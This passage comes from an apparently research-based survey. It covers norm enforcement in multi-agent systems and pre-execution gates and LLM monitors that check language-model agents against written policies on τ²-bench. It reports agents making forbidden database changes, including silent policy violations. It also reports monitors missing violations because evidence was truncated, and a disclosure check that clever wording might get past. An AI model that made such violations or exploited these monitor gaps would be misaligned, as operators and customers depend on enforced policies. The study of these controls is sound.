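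The researchers then required every organisation except the acting agent's own to approve each action, using a record they could all check. The same cheating now produced no crimes and no false convictions. However, each organisation could now veto the others' actions, so a dishonest one could block its rivals' lawful actions. The programmed cheating did not include such blocking.

Undoing an action can be less restrictive than blocking it. Grossi and colleagues imagine a rule against rolling a six. A system that blocks actions in advance would have to forbid every roll of the die, but a system that can reverse a roll only has to intervene when a six comes up. Undoing works for a database update, which the system can roll back, but not for confidential data that an agent has already published.

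Grossi and colleagues say that regimentation makes a system more predictable but less flexible and less efficient, and that most people prefer sanctions when the legal system is reliable. An operator can choose between blocking and sanctions for each norm. Blocking is most attractive for a prohibition when the software can recognise violations exactly, a single violation would do lasting harm, and a good excuse is unlikely. It is a poor choice for a rule against misleading messages, because the guard would have to determine how readers would interpret each message.

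### What a designer can guarantee when only some agents comply

When a system cannot block violations of a norm, its designer has to consider how many agents will comply. *Formal Frameworks for Verifying Normative Multi-agent Systems* points out that if a system's agents are unknown, the designer cannot assume that they obey its norms or even know them. Compliance can vary widely between agents. Okamoto and colleagues gave language models a purchasing rule, and across several wordings and levels of enforcement, overall compliance was 43.5% for one model and 89.5% for another.

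In *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance*, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2009) ask which agents have to comply for the system to achieve its purpose. In their example, four agents share one printer, two scanners and three PCs. Agent a needs the printer and a PC, b needs the printer and a scanner, c needs a scanner and a PC, and d needs only a scanner. Under the norm, an agent that holds everything it needs must give it all up at its next turn. The goal is for every agent to keep getting everything it needs.

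| Agents sure to comply | Is the goal guaranteed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| a, b and c | Yes | d can keep only one scanner |
| a, b and d | Yes | c can keep only one scanner |
| a and b | No | c and d can keep both scanners |
| a, c and d | No | b can keep the printer |
| b, c and d | No | a can keep the printer |

Agents a and b are both necessary, and together with either c or d they are sufficient. The number of agents that comply is therefore a poor guide to whether the goal is guaranteed, since only some groups of three guarantee it. Ågotnes and colleagues define a system's resilience as the largest number of agents such that any group of that size can break the norm without defeating the goal. Here the resilience is zero, because a or b alone can defeat the goal. If a left, the resilience would rise to one, because b would have the printer to itself and, if any one agent kept a scanner,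 the other scanner would still be available.

An operator can use this analysis to find where blocking would help most. If the print server took the printer back from any agent that held everything it needed, no agent could keep the printer indefinitely. The system could then tolerate any one agent breaking the norm, even with all four present, and the operator would not have to control the scanners or PCs.

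If the goal must hold however events unfold, as here, a designer can quickly check whether a given group's compliance is sufficient. The designer only needs to test the case in which nobody else complies, because further compliance only removes possible moves and so cannot create a new way to fail. For goals in general, this check is co-NP-complete, because some goals require that something remain possible, and extra compliance might remove that possibility. Finding a norm that works with a given group of reliable agents is even harder.

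All this assumes that the designer knows which agents are reliable. In *Reasoning under Compliance Assumptions in Normative Multiagent Systems*, Knobbout and Dastani (2012) show how much depends on such assumptions. In their example, two trains stand at opposite ends of a single-track tunnel, and each driver can wait or go. A norm forbids the second driver to wait while the first train has not yet gone through.

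The first driver can guarantee that both trains get through safely if they know whether the second driver will obey. The first driver can wait and then go if the second will obey, or go at once if the second will disobey and wait. Without this knowledge, the first driver can guarantee nothing, because both may go and crash, or both may wait forever.

Knobbout and Dastani also give a test for whether some agents can force others to violate a norm. The test runs in time polynomial in the size of the system and the norms. An agent forced into a violation is in much the same position as the office robot whose only exits led to occupied rooms. The agent's owner may decide not to let it join a system that would punish it for what others did.

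## How does a written policy become an automatic check on a language-model agent?

The guards in the formal theory enforce norms already written in logic. A company that uses a language-model agent for customer service usually has only a policy document, which it copies into the agent's instructions and relies on the model to follow. Before software can block a forbidden action, someone has to turn each sentence of the policy into a condition that the software can evaluate from the proposed action and the facts it has recorded.

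A written policy can be difficult to turn into an automatic check, as with the airline policy in τ²-bench, a public test in which agents serve simulated customers. The agent acts by calling tools, which are functions such as booking a flight or cancelling a reservation. One rule allows at most five passengers per booking, and software can check this by counting the names in the call. Another requires the customer to confirm the booking first, but the call is the same whether or not the customer confirmed. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, divided the policy into 43 requirements and found that software could check only 14 of them from the call alone. The other 29 depend on the conversation or on a record that the agent should have looked up. When two conversations lead to the same call but require different decisions, a check that uses only the call must decide at least one of them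 wrongly. Ferrando's condition for monitors describes the same limit.

### From a sentence to a rule

Engineers can write the checks by hand, but must then revise them whenever the policy changes. The NOMOS compiler (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) produces the checks from the policy document. Its output is a gate, software that allows or rejects each proposed tool call before it runs.

Each rule in the gate has an identifier, a type, a condition, a list of the tools it covers, and the policy sentence it came from. A "forbidden" rule blocks a call while its condition is true, and a "precondition" rule blocks a call until its condition is true. If the gate lacks a fact needed to evaluate the condition, a precondition blocks the call but a forbidden rule lets it through, so the compiler gives priority to preconditions for confirmations and authorizations.

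The compiler works in four passes:

1. Parse splits the document into clauses and notes which section each came from.
2. Extract uses a language model to propose rules for each clause. The model can only complete the phrase "block when" with a condition from a fixed list, and ordinary code then works out the type. In an earlier version the model wrote rules freely, and some of them blocked exactly what the policy allowed. The model repeats the whole job five times because its answers vary.
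3. Resolve tests every proposed rule for defects and repairs or rejects the faulty ones, without using a language model. It then keeps the rules that most of the five attempts produced.
4. Materialize writes the remaining rules to a file, with a report of every repair and rejection.

For example, Extract turns the airline's sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a rule that forbids calls to the flight-update tool when the cabin is basic economy. Resolve confirms that the condition is on the list, that the tool exists, and that calls to it include the reservation number needed to look up the cabin.

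People still have to prepare the list of 34 conditions for three customer-service domains and the code that evaluates each condition. They also prepare two tables, one listing the tools that can lift each condition and the other listing the arguments each condition reads.

While the agent works, the gate takes facts only from tool results and the customer's own messages. The agent's claim that "the customer has approved this" has no effect, much as a supplier's payment notice had no effect on a monitor that accepted evidence only from the bank. When the gate blocks a call, it returns an error that names the rule and the policy clause so the agent can try something else.

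### Defects in the extracted rules

The retail policy in τ²-bench tells the agent to authenticate customers at the start of the conversation by finding their user ID from an email address or a name and zip code. The language model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had authenticated the customer. The agent authenticates customers by calling two of those tools, so the rule would have prevented it from authenticating anyone or taking any action in a retail conversation.

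Resolve catches the error with a set operation. If T is the set of tools that a rule covers and E is the set of tools that can lift its condition, the repaired rule covers

T ∖ E

In the retail case, the repaired rule still blocks changes to orders but allows the two lookups. The table shows how many proposed rules had each of five defects, including this one.

| Defect | Example | Airline | Retail |
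|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the tools that would lift it | "Authenticate first" blocks authentication | 0 | 4 |
| Demands confirmation for reading data | The customer must approve a check of a flight's status | 5 | 0 |
| Reads an argument that the tool lacks | A rule about insurance covers the tool that updates flights | 8 | 1 |
| Has a condition that no tool can lift | Authentication is required, but the airline has no tool for it | 5 | 0 |
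| Covers every tool and cannot be narrowed | A rule about compensation covers all tools | 11 | 2 |
| Total | | 29 of 79 | 7 of 53 |

Only 10 of the 79 proposed airline rules and 5 of the 53 retail rules reached the gate. The extraction was better than these figures suggest, because five attempts naturally produce many copies of the same rule. Merging duplicates removed 42 airline proposals and 45 retail ones, and the compiler rejected the other 27 airline proposals and 3 retail ones.

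Without the checks, the defects would still have done serious damage. Yu and colleagues drew a separate batch of proposals and compiled it with and without the checks. Without them, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could never have worked properly. With all of them, the compiler produced 8 airline rules and 4 retail rules, all of which could work. Using a more powerful model for extraction did not remove the problem. Six of that model's 91 airline proposals read an argument that the tool lacked, and one of its rules would have blocked all 14 airline tools.

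Resolve checks each rule for deadlocks separately, so it can miss a deadlock between two rules that each block the tool that would lift the other's block. Yu and colleagues wrote such a pair, and the gate loaded it without reporting an error.

### Replaying old conversations

A rule can pass every structural check and still misstate the policy. The telecom policy in τ²-bench requires agents to check that a bill is overdue before they send a payment request. During development, the compiler turned this into a ban on sending payment requests while a bill is overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one.

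Yu and colleagues find such mistakes by replaying the new rules over recorded conversations in which an agent worked without a gate. They count how often each rule would have refused calls in conversations where the agent completed its task. The telecom rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The compiler had applied the same condition to the tool that restores a suspended line, where it would have refused none of 44 calls. The right repair was therefore to remove the condition from payment requests and keep it for restoring lines.

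The software flags any combination of rule and tool that would have refused at least 90% of such calls. It flagged none in the airline or retail domains. The highest rate was for airline bookings, where the confirmation rule would have refused five out of six calls. Most refusals in the replay happened because the agent had made two changes after a single "yes", whereas with the gate running it could have asked again.

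The threshold is too high to catch a rule that is wrong only some of the time. The airline's tool for updating flights also changes the cabin, and the policy lets basic-economy customers change cabin if they keep the same flights. The compiled rule blocks both flight and cabin changes. In the successful conversations, it would have refused 15 calls, all of which changed only the cabin. Yu and colleagues say four of these refusals would have been wrong. The other 11 calls may have broken requirements that the gate does not check, such as how the agent must present the price.

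### Violations before and after

To measure the gate's effect, Yu and colleagues counted violations in the transcripts using two further sets of rules, 16 for the airline and 11 for retail. They wrote these by hand because counting with the gate's own rules would have been circular. They considered only calls to tools that change data. The agent was Gemma-4-26B, an open-weight model small enough for a company to run on its own computers.

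| Domain | Calls that reached the tools | Violations | Violation rate | Calls without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, no gate | 353 | 234 | 66.3% | 119 |
| Airline, with gate | 116 | 3 | 2.6% | 113 |
| Retail, no gate | 611 | 188 | 30.8% | 423 |
| Retail, with gate | 582 | 40 | 6.9% | 542 |

The two airline rates have very different denominators, although both come from 250 conversations. The gate blocked 226 calls, which are not counted because they never reached the tools. The rate therefore measures how the agent behaves when it acts, not how often it acts. An agent whose gate blocked everything except one compliant call would have a violation rate of zero.

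The last column, calculated by subtraction from the others, better shows whether the gate merely stopped the agent from working. In the airline domain, the number of calls without a violation hardly changed, while violations fell by 231. In retail, the number without a violation rose by 119. These totals do not prove that every lawful request got through, because the conversations differed. The handwritten airline rules also contain the mistake about cabin changes, so they count some lawful calls as violations. Leaving out the ten calls that broke no other rule would lower the airline violation rate without a gate to 63.5%.

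Under the same airline rules, a second agent, Llama-3.3-70B, went from 413 calls to 28. Its violations fell from 359 to 2, and its calls without a violation fell from 54 to 26. Even so, the share of tasks it completed rose from 22.8% to 46.8%. That is 117 successful conversations, at least 89 of which involved no change to the data, since only 28 calls went through. An agent can do well on the airline test with few calls because, by Kang and colleagues' count, the right response in 24 of its 50 tasks is to refuse. With Gemma as the agent, completion rose from 39.2% to 47.6% for the airline and fell from 52.4% to 50.2% for retail, but neither difference was statistically significant.

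The violation rates also depend on how one reads the rule that customers must confirm each action. Yu and colleagues require a separate "yes" for every change. If one "yes" can cover several changes that the agent has announced together, the gate still lowers the violation rate from 36.8% to 2.6% for the airline and from 13.6% to 5.3% for retail. However, more than two-fifths of the airline violations without a gate count as violations only under the stricter reading.

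Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 concern two requirements that the compiler never turned into rules, one governing where refunds go and the other forbidding the exchange of an item for itself. The first version of the handwritten rules did not fully cover them either, and with that version the retail violation rate under the gate was only 3.3%. Yu and colleagues found the omissions when they had another language model review a sample of calls. If neither set of rules covers a requirement, the gate does not enforce it and the violation rate does not include breaches of it.

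Rules can also prevent an agent from completing many ordinary tasks. For a simulated office messaging assistant, Yu and colleagues compiled a security policy under which the agent could write only to people and channels, and open only web pages, that the user had named. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 90.5% to 14.3%, because office workers often make requests such as "summarise the article Bob posted", which require the agent to act on something it finds by reading. A similar policy for a travel assistant reduced the share only from 75% to 70%, because travellers usually name the hotel or restaurant they want.

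### Following dependencies between agents

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, translate policies into Datalog, a logic language designed for querying databases. Their system, FORGE, can enforce a rule such as

Deny(a) :- ProtectedAPICall(a), not HasApproval(a)

which blocks action a if it calls a protected service and has no approval. A Datalog rule can refer to other rules and to itself, so it can follow a chain of influence of any length. Evaluation always ends with a definite answer.

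FORGE records every tool call, result and message, including messages between agents, in a graph with an arrow from each event to any later event that may have depended on it. Palumbo and colleagues tested this on a system of five agents that assesses the effects of medicines. One agent queries a US Food and Drug Administration database and needs a supervisor's approval in each new session. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorized queries in 15 trials. With FORGE they made none, because an approval counted only if the graph linked it to the same session. The system reached the correct answer in all 15 trials with and without FORGE, and the average trial took 67 seconds with FORGE and 59 without it. NOMOS keeps no such graph, so it could not distinguish approvals from different sessions unless somebody wrote a new condition for that purpose.

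FORGE's airline rules also handle the cabin change correctly. They block an update to a basic-economy booking only if it changes the flights. NOMOS could do the same with an extra condition, but a person would have to add it to the list.

Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that an action the Datalog policy denies will never run if FORGE intercepts every relevant action and records the facts accurately. A gate can check only the calls that pass through it, so it cannot stop an agent from promising a refund in conversation or using a network connection that isn't linked to the gate.

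FORGE's τ²-bench trials used stronger agents than Yu and colleagues: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With FORGE, average task completion rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for retail. FORGE blocked 93 calls in 600 airline conversations, compared with NOMOS's 226 in 250. The two sets of rules differ, but the gap suggests that the violation rate of 66.3% reflects a weak agent as well as a demanding policy. Task completion is a poor measure of compliance. In 17 retail conversations without FORGE, agents looked up products before authenticating the customer, and 13 of those conversations still received full marks.

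### Asking a second model at every call

PolicyGuard, a system by Kang and colleagues, uses a second language model to apply the policy instead of reducing it to fixed conditions. Whenever the agent tries to call a tool that changes data, the second model reads the policy, the conversation and a checklist for that tool. It then approves the call or blocks it with a message that names the missing step, such as offering insurance.

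The researchers measured how many of the 50 airline tasks an agent completed in all four of its attempts. PolicyGuard raised the figure from 46% to 58% for GPT 5.4, from 72% to 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 48% to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. ToolGuard, an earlier system of compiled checks, scored 52%, 58% and 44% with the same three models. ToolGuard's checks cannot read the conversation, so this comparison is weak evidence about gates like NOMOS that record the customer's answers. When the researchers hid the conversation from a version of PolicyGuard without the checklist, the agent failed every attempt at tasks that required a change. Its success rate was 26% when that version could read the conversation.

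The confirmation rule shows how differently the three systems can interpret the same sentence.

| System | What counts as confirmation in the airline domain | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| NOMOS | A "yes" that no earlier attempt has used up | Blocks a retry after a technical failure |
| FORGE | A "yes" at any earlier point in the conversation | Accepts a "yes" that the customer gave for a different change |
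| PolicyGuard | Whatever the second model judges to be agreement | Rejects a clear "yes" or accepts an inadequate one |

In a test of NOMOS, a booking failed because of a formatting mistake, the gate wrongly blocked the second attempt, and the agent passed the customer to a human. In PolicyGuard, Gemini rejected "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment" because it was not the single word "yes". Language models can also get simple facts wrong. The model that reviewed Yu and colleagues' sample wrongly classified bookings made 23 hours earlier as outside a 24-hour cancellation window.

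### Cost, speed and who checks the translation

| | NOMOS | FORGE | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical time per decision | 3 microseconds | Under 1 millisecond | 8 to 19 seconds |
| Model calls while the agent works | None | None, unless a rule asks for one | One for each attempted change |
| What it can test | Conditions on a prepared list | Relations among recorded events, including events from several agents | Anything the model can judge from the policy and conversation |
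| What people must do | Write the conditions and look for rules with the wrong meaning | Compare the Datalog with the policy | Audit the checklist and the model's decisions |

PolicyGuard added 0.7 to 1.6 cents and 13 to 45 seconds to a conversation. Such delays might be acceptable for a flight booking but not for an agent that makes hundreds of changes an hour. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt PolicyGuard from its published description, it did not differ significantly from their gate in task completion, but conversations took 74% longer. When they replaced the second model with one that ran locally, the share of tasks completed in all five attempts was 16%, compared with 32% for the gate. Compiling the airline policy took 40 model calls, which cost nothing on local computers and $1.02 with a commercial model.

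Somebody still has to check the translation in all of these systems. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that a translation from prose into Datalog "carries no formal guarantee", and they recommend checking that every requirement has a rule and that every rule has a basis in the policy. NOMOS automatically searches for rules that cannot work, but a workable rule can still misstate the policy, as the cabin rule does. PolicyGuard also gives the model the original text, which limits the damage from a faulty checklist. Kang and colleagues compared their airline checklist with the policy by hand. The checklist covered 34 of the 43 requirements exactly, 8 partly and 1 not at all, and it listed three free bags instead of four for some customers.

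In *interwhen* (2026), a language model writes a precise specification of the policy, then a program that checks compliance, along with a proof that the program matches the specification. The proof rules out errors in the program, but if the model has misread the refund policy, the program will enforce the misreading. *ToolGuardian* (2026) likewise treats its logic rules as an executable specification, not as evidence that the policy is complete, and recommends testing them with scenarios that other people have written.

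A designer can also combine fixed rules with a model's judgement. The policy language in *Sapien* (2026) describes permitted sequences of tool calls, and sends a language model only the conditions that need interpretation. FORGE allows this too. In one demonstration, a manager asked an assistant when an employee was free. A fixed rule determined whether the manager could ask, and a language model checked whether the reply revealed private reasons. It blocked a draft that mentioned medical appointments, and the next draft gave only the times the employee was unavailable or free. Palumbo and colleagues warn that a cleverly worded disclosure could still get past the model.

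These gates can delay one action until another is done, but they cannot make the agent start an action it has not attempted. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes a method for enforcing duties to act, using an in-car assistant. One rule says that when the assistant turns on the air conditioning, it must close any window that is more than 20% open. At the start of a conversation, a language model translates the rule into a trigger, a reading to take, a threshold and an action. If the four windows are 25%, 100%, 0% and 10% open, the software identifies the two that must be closed and gives the assistant the exact commands, along with the readings that justify them.

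## Do checks before execution make language-model agents follow the rules?

A gate stops the forbidden calls it recognises, so it makes an agent more compliant overall only if it recognises most of them. It makes the agent more useful only if it also lets lawful calls through and the agent handles refusals well. Two studies from 2026 tested gates on the same airline tasks and had different results. In one, four short pieces of code raised the share of tasks an agent completed from 30% to 42%. In the other, gates run by a language model made no significant difference to how often agents broke the rules.

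### How τ²-bench works

Both studies used τ²-bench, in which a language model plays each customer and the agent's tools read or change a database. After a conversation, software compares the final database with an answer key and checks whether the agent told the customer what the task required. If the policy forbids everything the customer asks for, the database should be unchanged.

Some of the tools do not enforce the policy. The airline allows a cancellation only if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is in business class, or insurance covers the reason. But the cancellation tool cancels any existing reservation and reports success, even when none of these conditions is met. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, call this a silent policy violation, because no error message alerts the agent or the operator.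 The retail tools are stricter. The order cancellation tool returns an error unless the order is still pending.

Agents often succeed at a task in one run and fail it in the next, so researchers also measure consistency. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the estimated chance that k runs would all succeed is

passᵏ = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from c. An agent that succeeds in three of five runs has a pass² of 3/10, even though it succeeds 60% of the time.

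### Four gates written by hand

Reddy and colleagues wrote four gates for the airline. Each is a small function that reads the proposed call and the current database:

- The cancellation gate blocks the cancellation of ineligible reservations.
- The baggage gate blocks updates that charge wrongly for bags or remove bags against the policy.
- The passenger gate blocks changes to the number of passengers, which the policy never allows.
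- The read-first gate blocks changes to a record that the agent has not yet looked up.

When a gate rejects a call, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. If a gate's code crashes, the call goes through.

The main agent was gpt-4o-mini, a small, cheap model. Without gates, 78% of its failures left the database wrong without any tool reporting an error. The researchers ran all 50 tasks five times with and without the gates, then repeated the comparison with 15 new runs of each task.

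| | Without gates | With gates | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 74 of 250 (29.6%) | 105 of 250 (42.0%) | 12.4 points |
| Replication | 231 of 750 (30.8%) | 323 of 750 (43.1%) | 12.3 points |

The agent also became more consistent. In the first experiment, the share of tasks it completed in all five runs rose from 8% to 26%.

If the gates caused the improvement, it should be concentrated in the tasks where they rejected something. They did so in 26 of the 50 tasks, where success rose by 19.2 points, from 13.8% to 33.1%. These tasks therefore contributed

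26/50 × 19.2 ≈ 10 points

of the overall gain of 12.4. Success on the other 24 tasks rose by 5 points, which may be chance.

A gate that reads the database is especially useful when a customer lies. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the gates succeeded in all 16 attempts, while agents without them succeeded in at most one of 16. A better prompt might not help here, because the agent may know the rule and still believe the customer.

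An agent does not always succeed after a rejection. In another task, the gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which never found a permitted alternative and failed all five runs.

### Which gates were right

Reddy and colleagues checked the calls each gate rejected against the answer key and counted a rejection as right if the key did not include that call. They also tested a fifth gate, for basic-economy tickets, and measured how success changed when they removed each gate from the set of five.

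| Gate | Rejections | Right | Share right | Change in success when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | 100% | −2 points |
| Read first | 90 | 70 | 78% | +3 points |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 5% | +3 points |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 83% | +6 points |
| Passenger number | 9 | 9 | 100% | +4 points |

The researchers conclude that the cancellation gate accounted for nearly all of the benefit. It made half of all the rejections, all of its rejections were correct, and it was the only gate whose removal lowered success. However, removing it lowered success by only 2 points, while the four gates together raised it by 12, so the removal test alone is weak evidence for that conclusion.

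The baggage gate used no model and always gave the same answer for the same input, but 40 of its 42 rejections were wrong. The audit slightly overstates the read-first gate's errors. If an agent tries to make a correct change without looking up the record, the gate refuses, as its rule requires, but the audit counts the refusal as wrong because the change is in the answer key.

The gates added little where the tools already enforced their own rules. On eight retail tasks, agents succeeded in 40 of 64 runs without gates and 37 of 64 with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the drop came from a bug that made the gates block corrected attempts the tool would have accepted. On BFCL, a function-calling test in which bad calls usually produce errors, a gate that checked whether the called function existed rejected nothing in 200 tasks.

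A stronger agent, gpt-5.2, scored 61.2% on the airline tasks without the gates and 71.6% with the same four gates. The gain (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 20.8 points) comes from a single experiment. The gates rejected a call in 43 of the 250 runs. If most of those rejections were right, this agent still attempted changes that broke the encoded rules. On three tasks where the gates rejected calls, it did worse with them than without.

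The researchers wrote the gates from the airline's policy and tested them on the airline's tasks. The replication used the same tasks, so it shows that the gain was not due to chance variation between runs, but it does not show that the gates would work on new requests. The experiment also does not separate the effect of blocking a call from the effect of telling the agent why it was blocked.

### Gates run by a language model

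Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, used the 50 airline tasks and 40 retail tasks. Two agents, gpt-4.1-mini and gpt-4.1, did each task three times under four conditions, which gave 2,160 conversations:

- **No gate:** The agent's calls run as usual.
- **Verification:** A language model, gpt-4.1-mini, checks each proposed change against the policy and records any objection, but the change still goes ahead.
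- **Correction:** The agent sees the objection and can revise the call up to twice. If the checker still objects, the last version goes ahead.
- **Safe termination:** If the checker still objects after the revisions, the software blocks the change, ends the conversation and hands the customer to a human.

Only safe termination can prevent a change that the agent insists on making. Im counted a forbidden write whenever an agent changed the database in a task whose answer key contained no change. The count therefore omits changes with the wrong details in tasks that required a change, and it cannot be compared directly with the 66% violation rate that Yu and colleagues measured per call.

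Without gates, agents made forbidden writes in 60 of 540 conversations, or 11.1%. Almost all of these were in the airline domain, where the rate was 19.3%, compared with 0.8% in retail. The airline rate is a share of all airline conversations, but a forbidden write in this sense is possible only when the agent should change nothing. If that applies to 24 of the 50 airline tasks, as Kang and colleagues counted, agents made a forbidden write in about 40% of the airline conversations where one was possible.

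Safe termination had little effect on these numbers. The table shows forbidden writes, calculated from Im's paired comparisons. Each cell covers 150 airline or 120 retail conversations.

| Domain and agent | No gate | Safe termination |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, gpt-4.1 | 27 | 27 |
| Airline, gpt-4.1-mini | 31 | 24 |
| Retail, gpt-4.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Retail, gpt-4.1-mini | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 60 | 54 |

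None of the differences was statistically significant. Im also checked whether agents changed the database when they should and left it alone otherwise. For gpt-4.1 in retail, safe termination made 17 right outcomes wrong and corrected only 4 wrong ones. This difference was also not significant after correction for the number of tests, but it suggests that the gate was stopping lawful changes.

### Facts that never reached the checker

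Im traced two of the retail failures and found that the checker had not been given the facts it needed. The software sent it only the last 20 messages of the conversation, each cut to 800 characters. If these came to more than 6,000 characters in total, it sent only the last eight.

In one conversation, a customer asked for a permitted change to an order. Truncation removed the order's status, which was at character 950 of a 1,304-character tool result. The checker rejected the change five times, mostly because it could not confirm the status, and the software then ended the conversation. In the other, the agent authenticated the customer early on, but long tool results later pushed the text over the limit, and the messages showing the authentication were cut. The agent gave up after three rejections.

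Retail is more exposed to this fault, because 59% of its tool results were longer than 800 characters, compared with 28% for the airline. After the cut, a pending order and a shipped one could look the same to the checker, which violates Ferrando's condition for monitors. Im calls the fault only a candidate cause, and did not repeat the experiment with the software fixed.

The missing facts explain why the gate refused lawful changes in retail. They are a weaker explanation for why it allowed forbidden changes for the airline, because a checker that blocks changes whenever evidence is missing should block too many. Safe termination ended only 15 conversations in the experiment. More likely, gpt-4.1-mini often failed to recognise forbidden changes, since it did just as badly when Im used it to judge whole conversations.

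### Language models as monitors

Many companies use a language model as a monitor that reads transcripts afterwards and marks each one as a pass or a fail. Im had gpt-4.1-mini judge all 2,160 conversations twice. It gave the same verdict both times in 98.2% of cases, but agreed with the benchmark's scoring in only 56.2%. Of the 1,007 conversations that the benchmark marked as fails, the judge passed 929.

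Im and a colleague then labelled 120 conversations by hand, without seeing the answer key or any automatic verdict. They confirmed 11 forbidden writes and found 55 conversations correct in every respect. The table shows how judges with the full transcript did on these, alongside the benchmark's scoring and a simple rule described below.

| Evaluator | Forbidden writes passed, of 11 | Correct conversations failed, of 55 |
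|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| gpt-4.1-mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| gpt-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| gpt-4.1 with the policy | 10 | 3 |
| gpt-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| gpt-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Benchmark scoring | 0 | 9 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |

Giving the policy to the weaker models hardly changed their verdicts. Giving it to gpt-5.6 Sol made it catch every forbidden write, but it then also marked as failures most of the conversations in which the agent had done nothing wrong. A company using it that way would have to review many false alarms.

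The simple rule, which Im calls the boundary evaluator, compares whether the task called for a change to the database with whether the agent made one. It needs no language model. Its perfect score on forbidden writes follows from Im's definition, which counted a case only if the agent had made a change that the answer key did not expect. But the rule missed 29 of the 53 conversations in which annotators found that the agent had made a wrong decision about changing the database. In 25 of those 29, a change was due but the agent got its content or timing wrong.

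A live service has no answer key that shows whether a request should lead to a change. Im suggests recording the answer for each type of request. That would work for requests to change the number of passengers, because the answer is always no, but not for cancellations, where it depends on the ticket. The company would need code that looks up the ticket and applies the four conditions. It could then run that code before each cancellation and block any that violate the conditions.

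People also found compliance hard to judge. After settling on a clearer definition, the two annotators agreed in 74% of conversations on whether the agent had followed the policy. None of the automatic evaluators matched their final compliance labels more often than labelling every conversation "compliant" would.

### Why the two studies disagree

| | Reddy and colleagues | Im |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | gpt-4o-mini, gpt-5.2 | gpt-4.1-mini, gpt-4.1 |
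| What decides | Code for four rules | gpt-4.1-mini, applying the whole policy |
| Evidence | Database records | A shortened conversation |
| After a rejection | The call never runs, and the agent can try again | The call runs anyway, or the conversation ends, depending on the condition |
| Main measure | Tasks completed | Forbidden writes |
| Airline result | Gains of 12.4 and 10.4 points | 58 forbidden writes without gates, 51 with safe termination |

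The measures differ, so the results do not strictly contradict each other. Reddy and colleagues did not count violations before and after, and an agent can complete a task despite breaking a rule along the way. Im reports that Rabinovich and colleagues found that 8% to 17% of database changes in the airline domain broke the policy even though the final database was correct. Im's experiment also does not rule out a moderate benefit. Forbidden writes by gpt-4.1-mini fell by about a quarter, and 150 conversations per condition are too few to tell whether that was due to chance.

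The most convincing explanation is that the checks differed in the quality of their decisions. The cancellation gate was never wrong, but it had the complete record and only had to answer a question that a few facts settle. Im's checker had to apply a whole policy to partial evidence. Yu and colleagues' gate also decides with code, and it sharply reduced violations, which fits this explanation.

Code is not always better than a model. PolicyGuard's second model did better on the airline tasks than ToolGuard's compiled code. In a later comparison with GPT 5.4, reported in *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), ToolGuard raised average success from 87% to 97% on tasks where the agent had to refuse, but lowered it from 43% to 21% on tasks where the agent had to make a change that the rules allowed. A study that tested only refusals would have missed that drop.

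### Combining code with a decision model

*Think Before You Act* (2026) presents JevAct, a decision gate with two parts. Code first works out what the records can settle, such as the hours since a booking. A decision model then answers questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for this change. The model writes no text and returns only probabilities for fixed answers. The gate treats an answer as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is 5% or less. It sends a faulty call back to the agent up to twice, and the agent's next attempt then runs unchecked.

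Another language model writes the code and the questions from the policy in advance. The first version of the airline code wrongly flagged 11.3% of correct changes. This fell to 1.4% after the model reviewed examples of flagged calls, so a similar review might have caught the faulty baggage gate.

The researchers tested parts of the system separately on the 50 airline tasks, with GPT-4.1 as the agent and one run per task.

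| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No gate | 50% |
| Every change sent back once, without a check | 50% |
| Decision model only | 57% |
| Code only | 68% |
| Code and decision model | 72% |

Code provided most of the benefit, as the comparison of Im with Reddy and colleagues would suggest. But each task counts for 2 percentage points, so the gap between 68% and 72% is only two tasks and means little. The result also depended on the agent. With gpt-oss-120b, asking the agent to reconsider every change raised the share of tasks completed in all three runs from 32% to 42%, as much as the full gate did. That agent may therefore have benefited mainly from the chance to reconsider.

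With the checks, the share of airline tasks completed in all three runs rose by 2 to 10 points for four of the six agents and fell by 2 and 4 points for the other two. One reason for the mixed results is that the questions cover the policy but not everything the customer wants. Of 101 incorrect airline calls, 42 passed all the compiled questions.

The gains were larger in τ²-bench's telecom domain, where the agent helps customers repair their phone service. The usual failure there is giving up too soon. JevAct adds a check that runs when the agent tries to transfer the customer to a human or says that nothing more can be done. If the agent hasn't tried a required troubleshooting step, the check sends it back to that step once. In effect, the agent has an obligation to try those steps, with the hand-off as the deadline.

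All eight agents improved on telecom tasks. The share of tasks completed in all three runs rose by 17 percentage points on average, and from 39.5% to 80.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. However, the gain disappeared when gpt-oss-120b played the customer instead of GPT-4.1. The improvement therefore depends partly on how the simulated customer responds, and the experiment cannot show which model responds more like real customers.

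### Guiding the agent through a procedure

A gate on database changes can miss a violation that happens earlier. The telecom manual requires agents to diagnose a fault, tell the customer how to fix it and verify the result. The customer carries out many of the fixes on their own phone, so the agent could skip the diagnosis without making a tool call that the gate would check.

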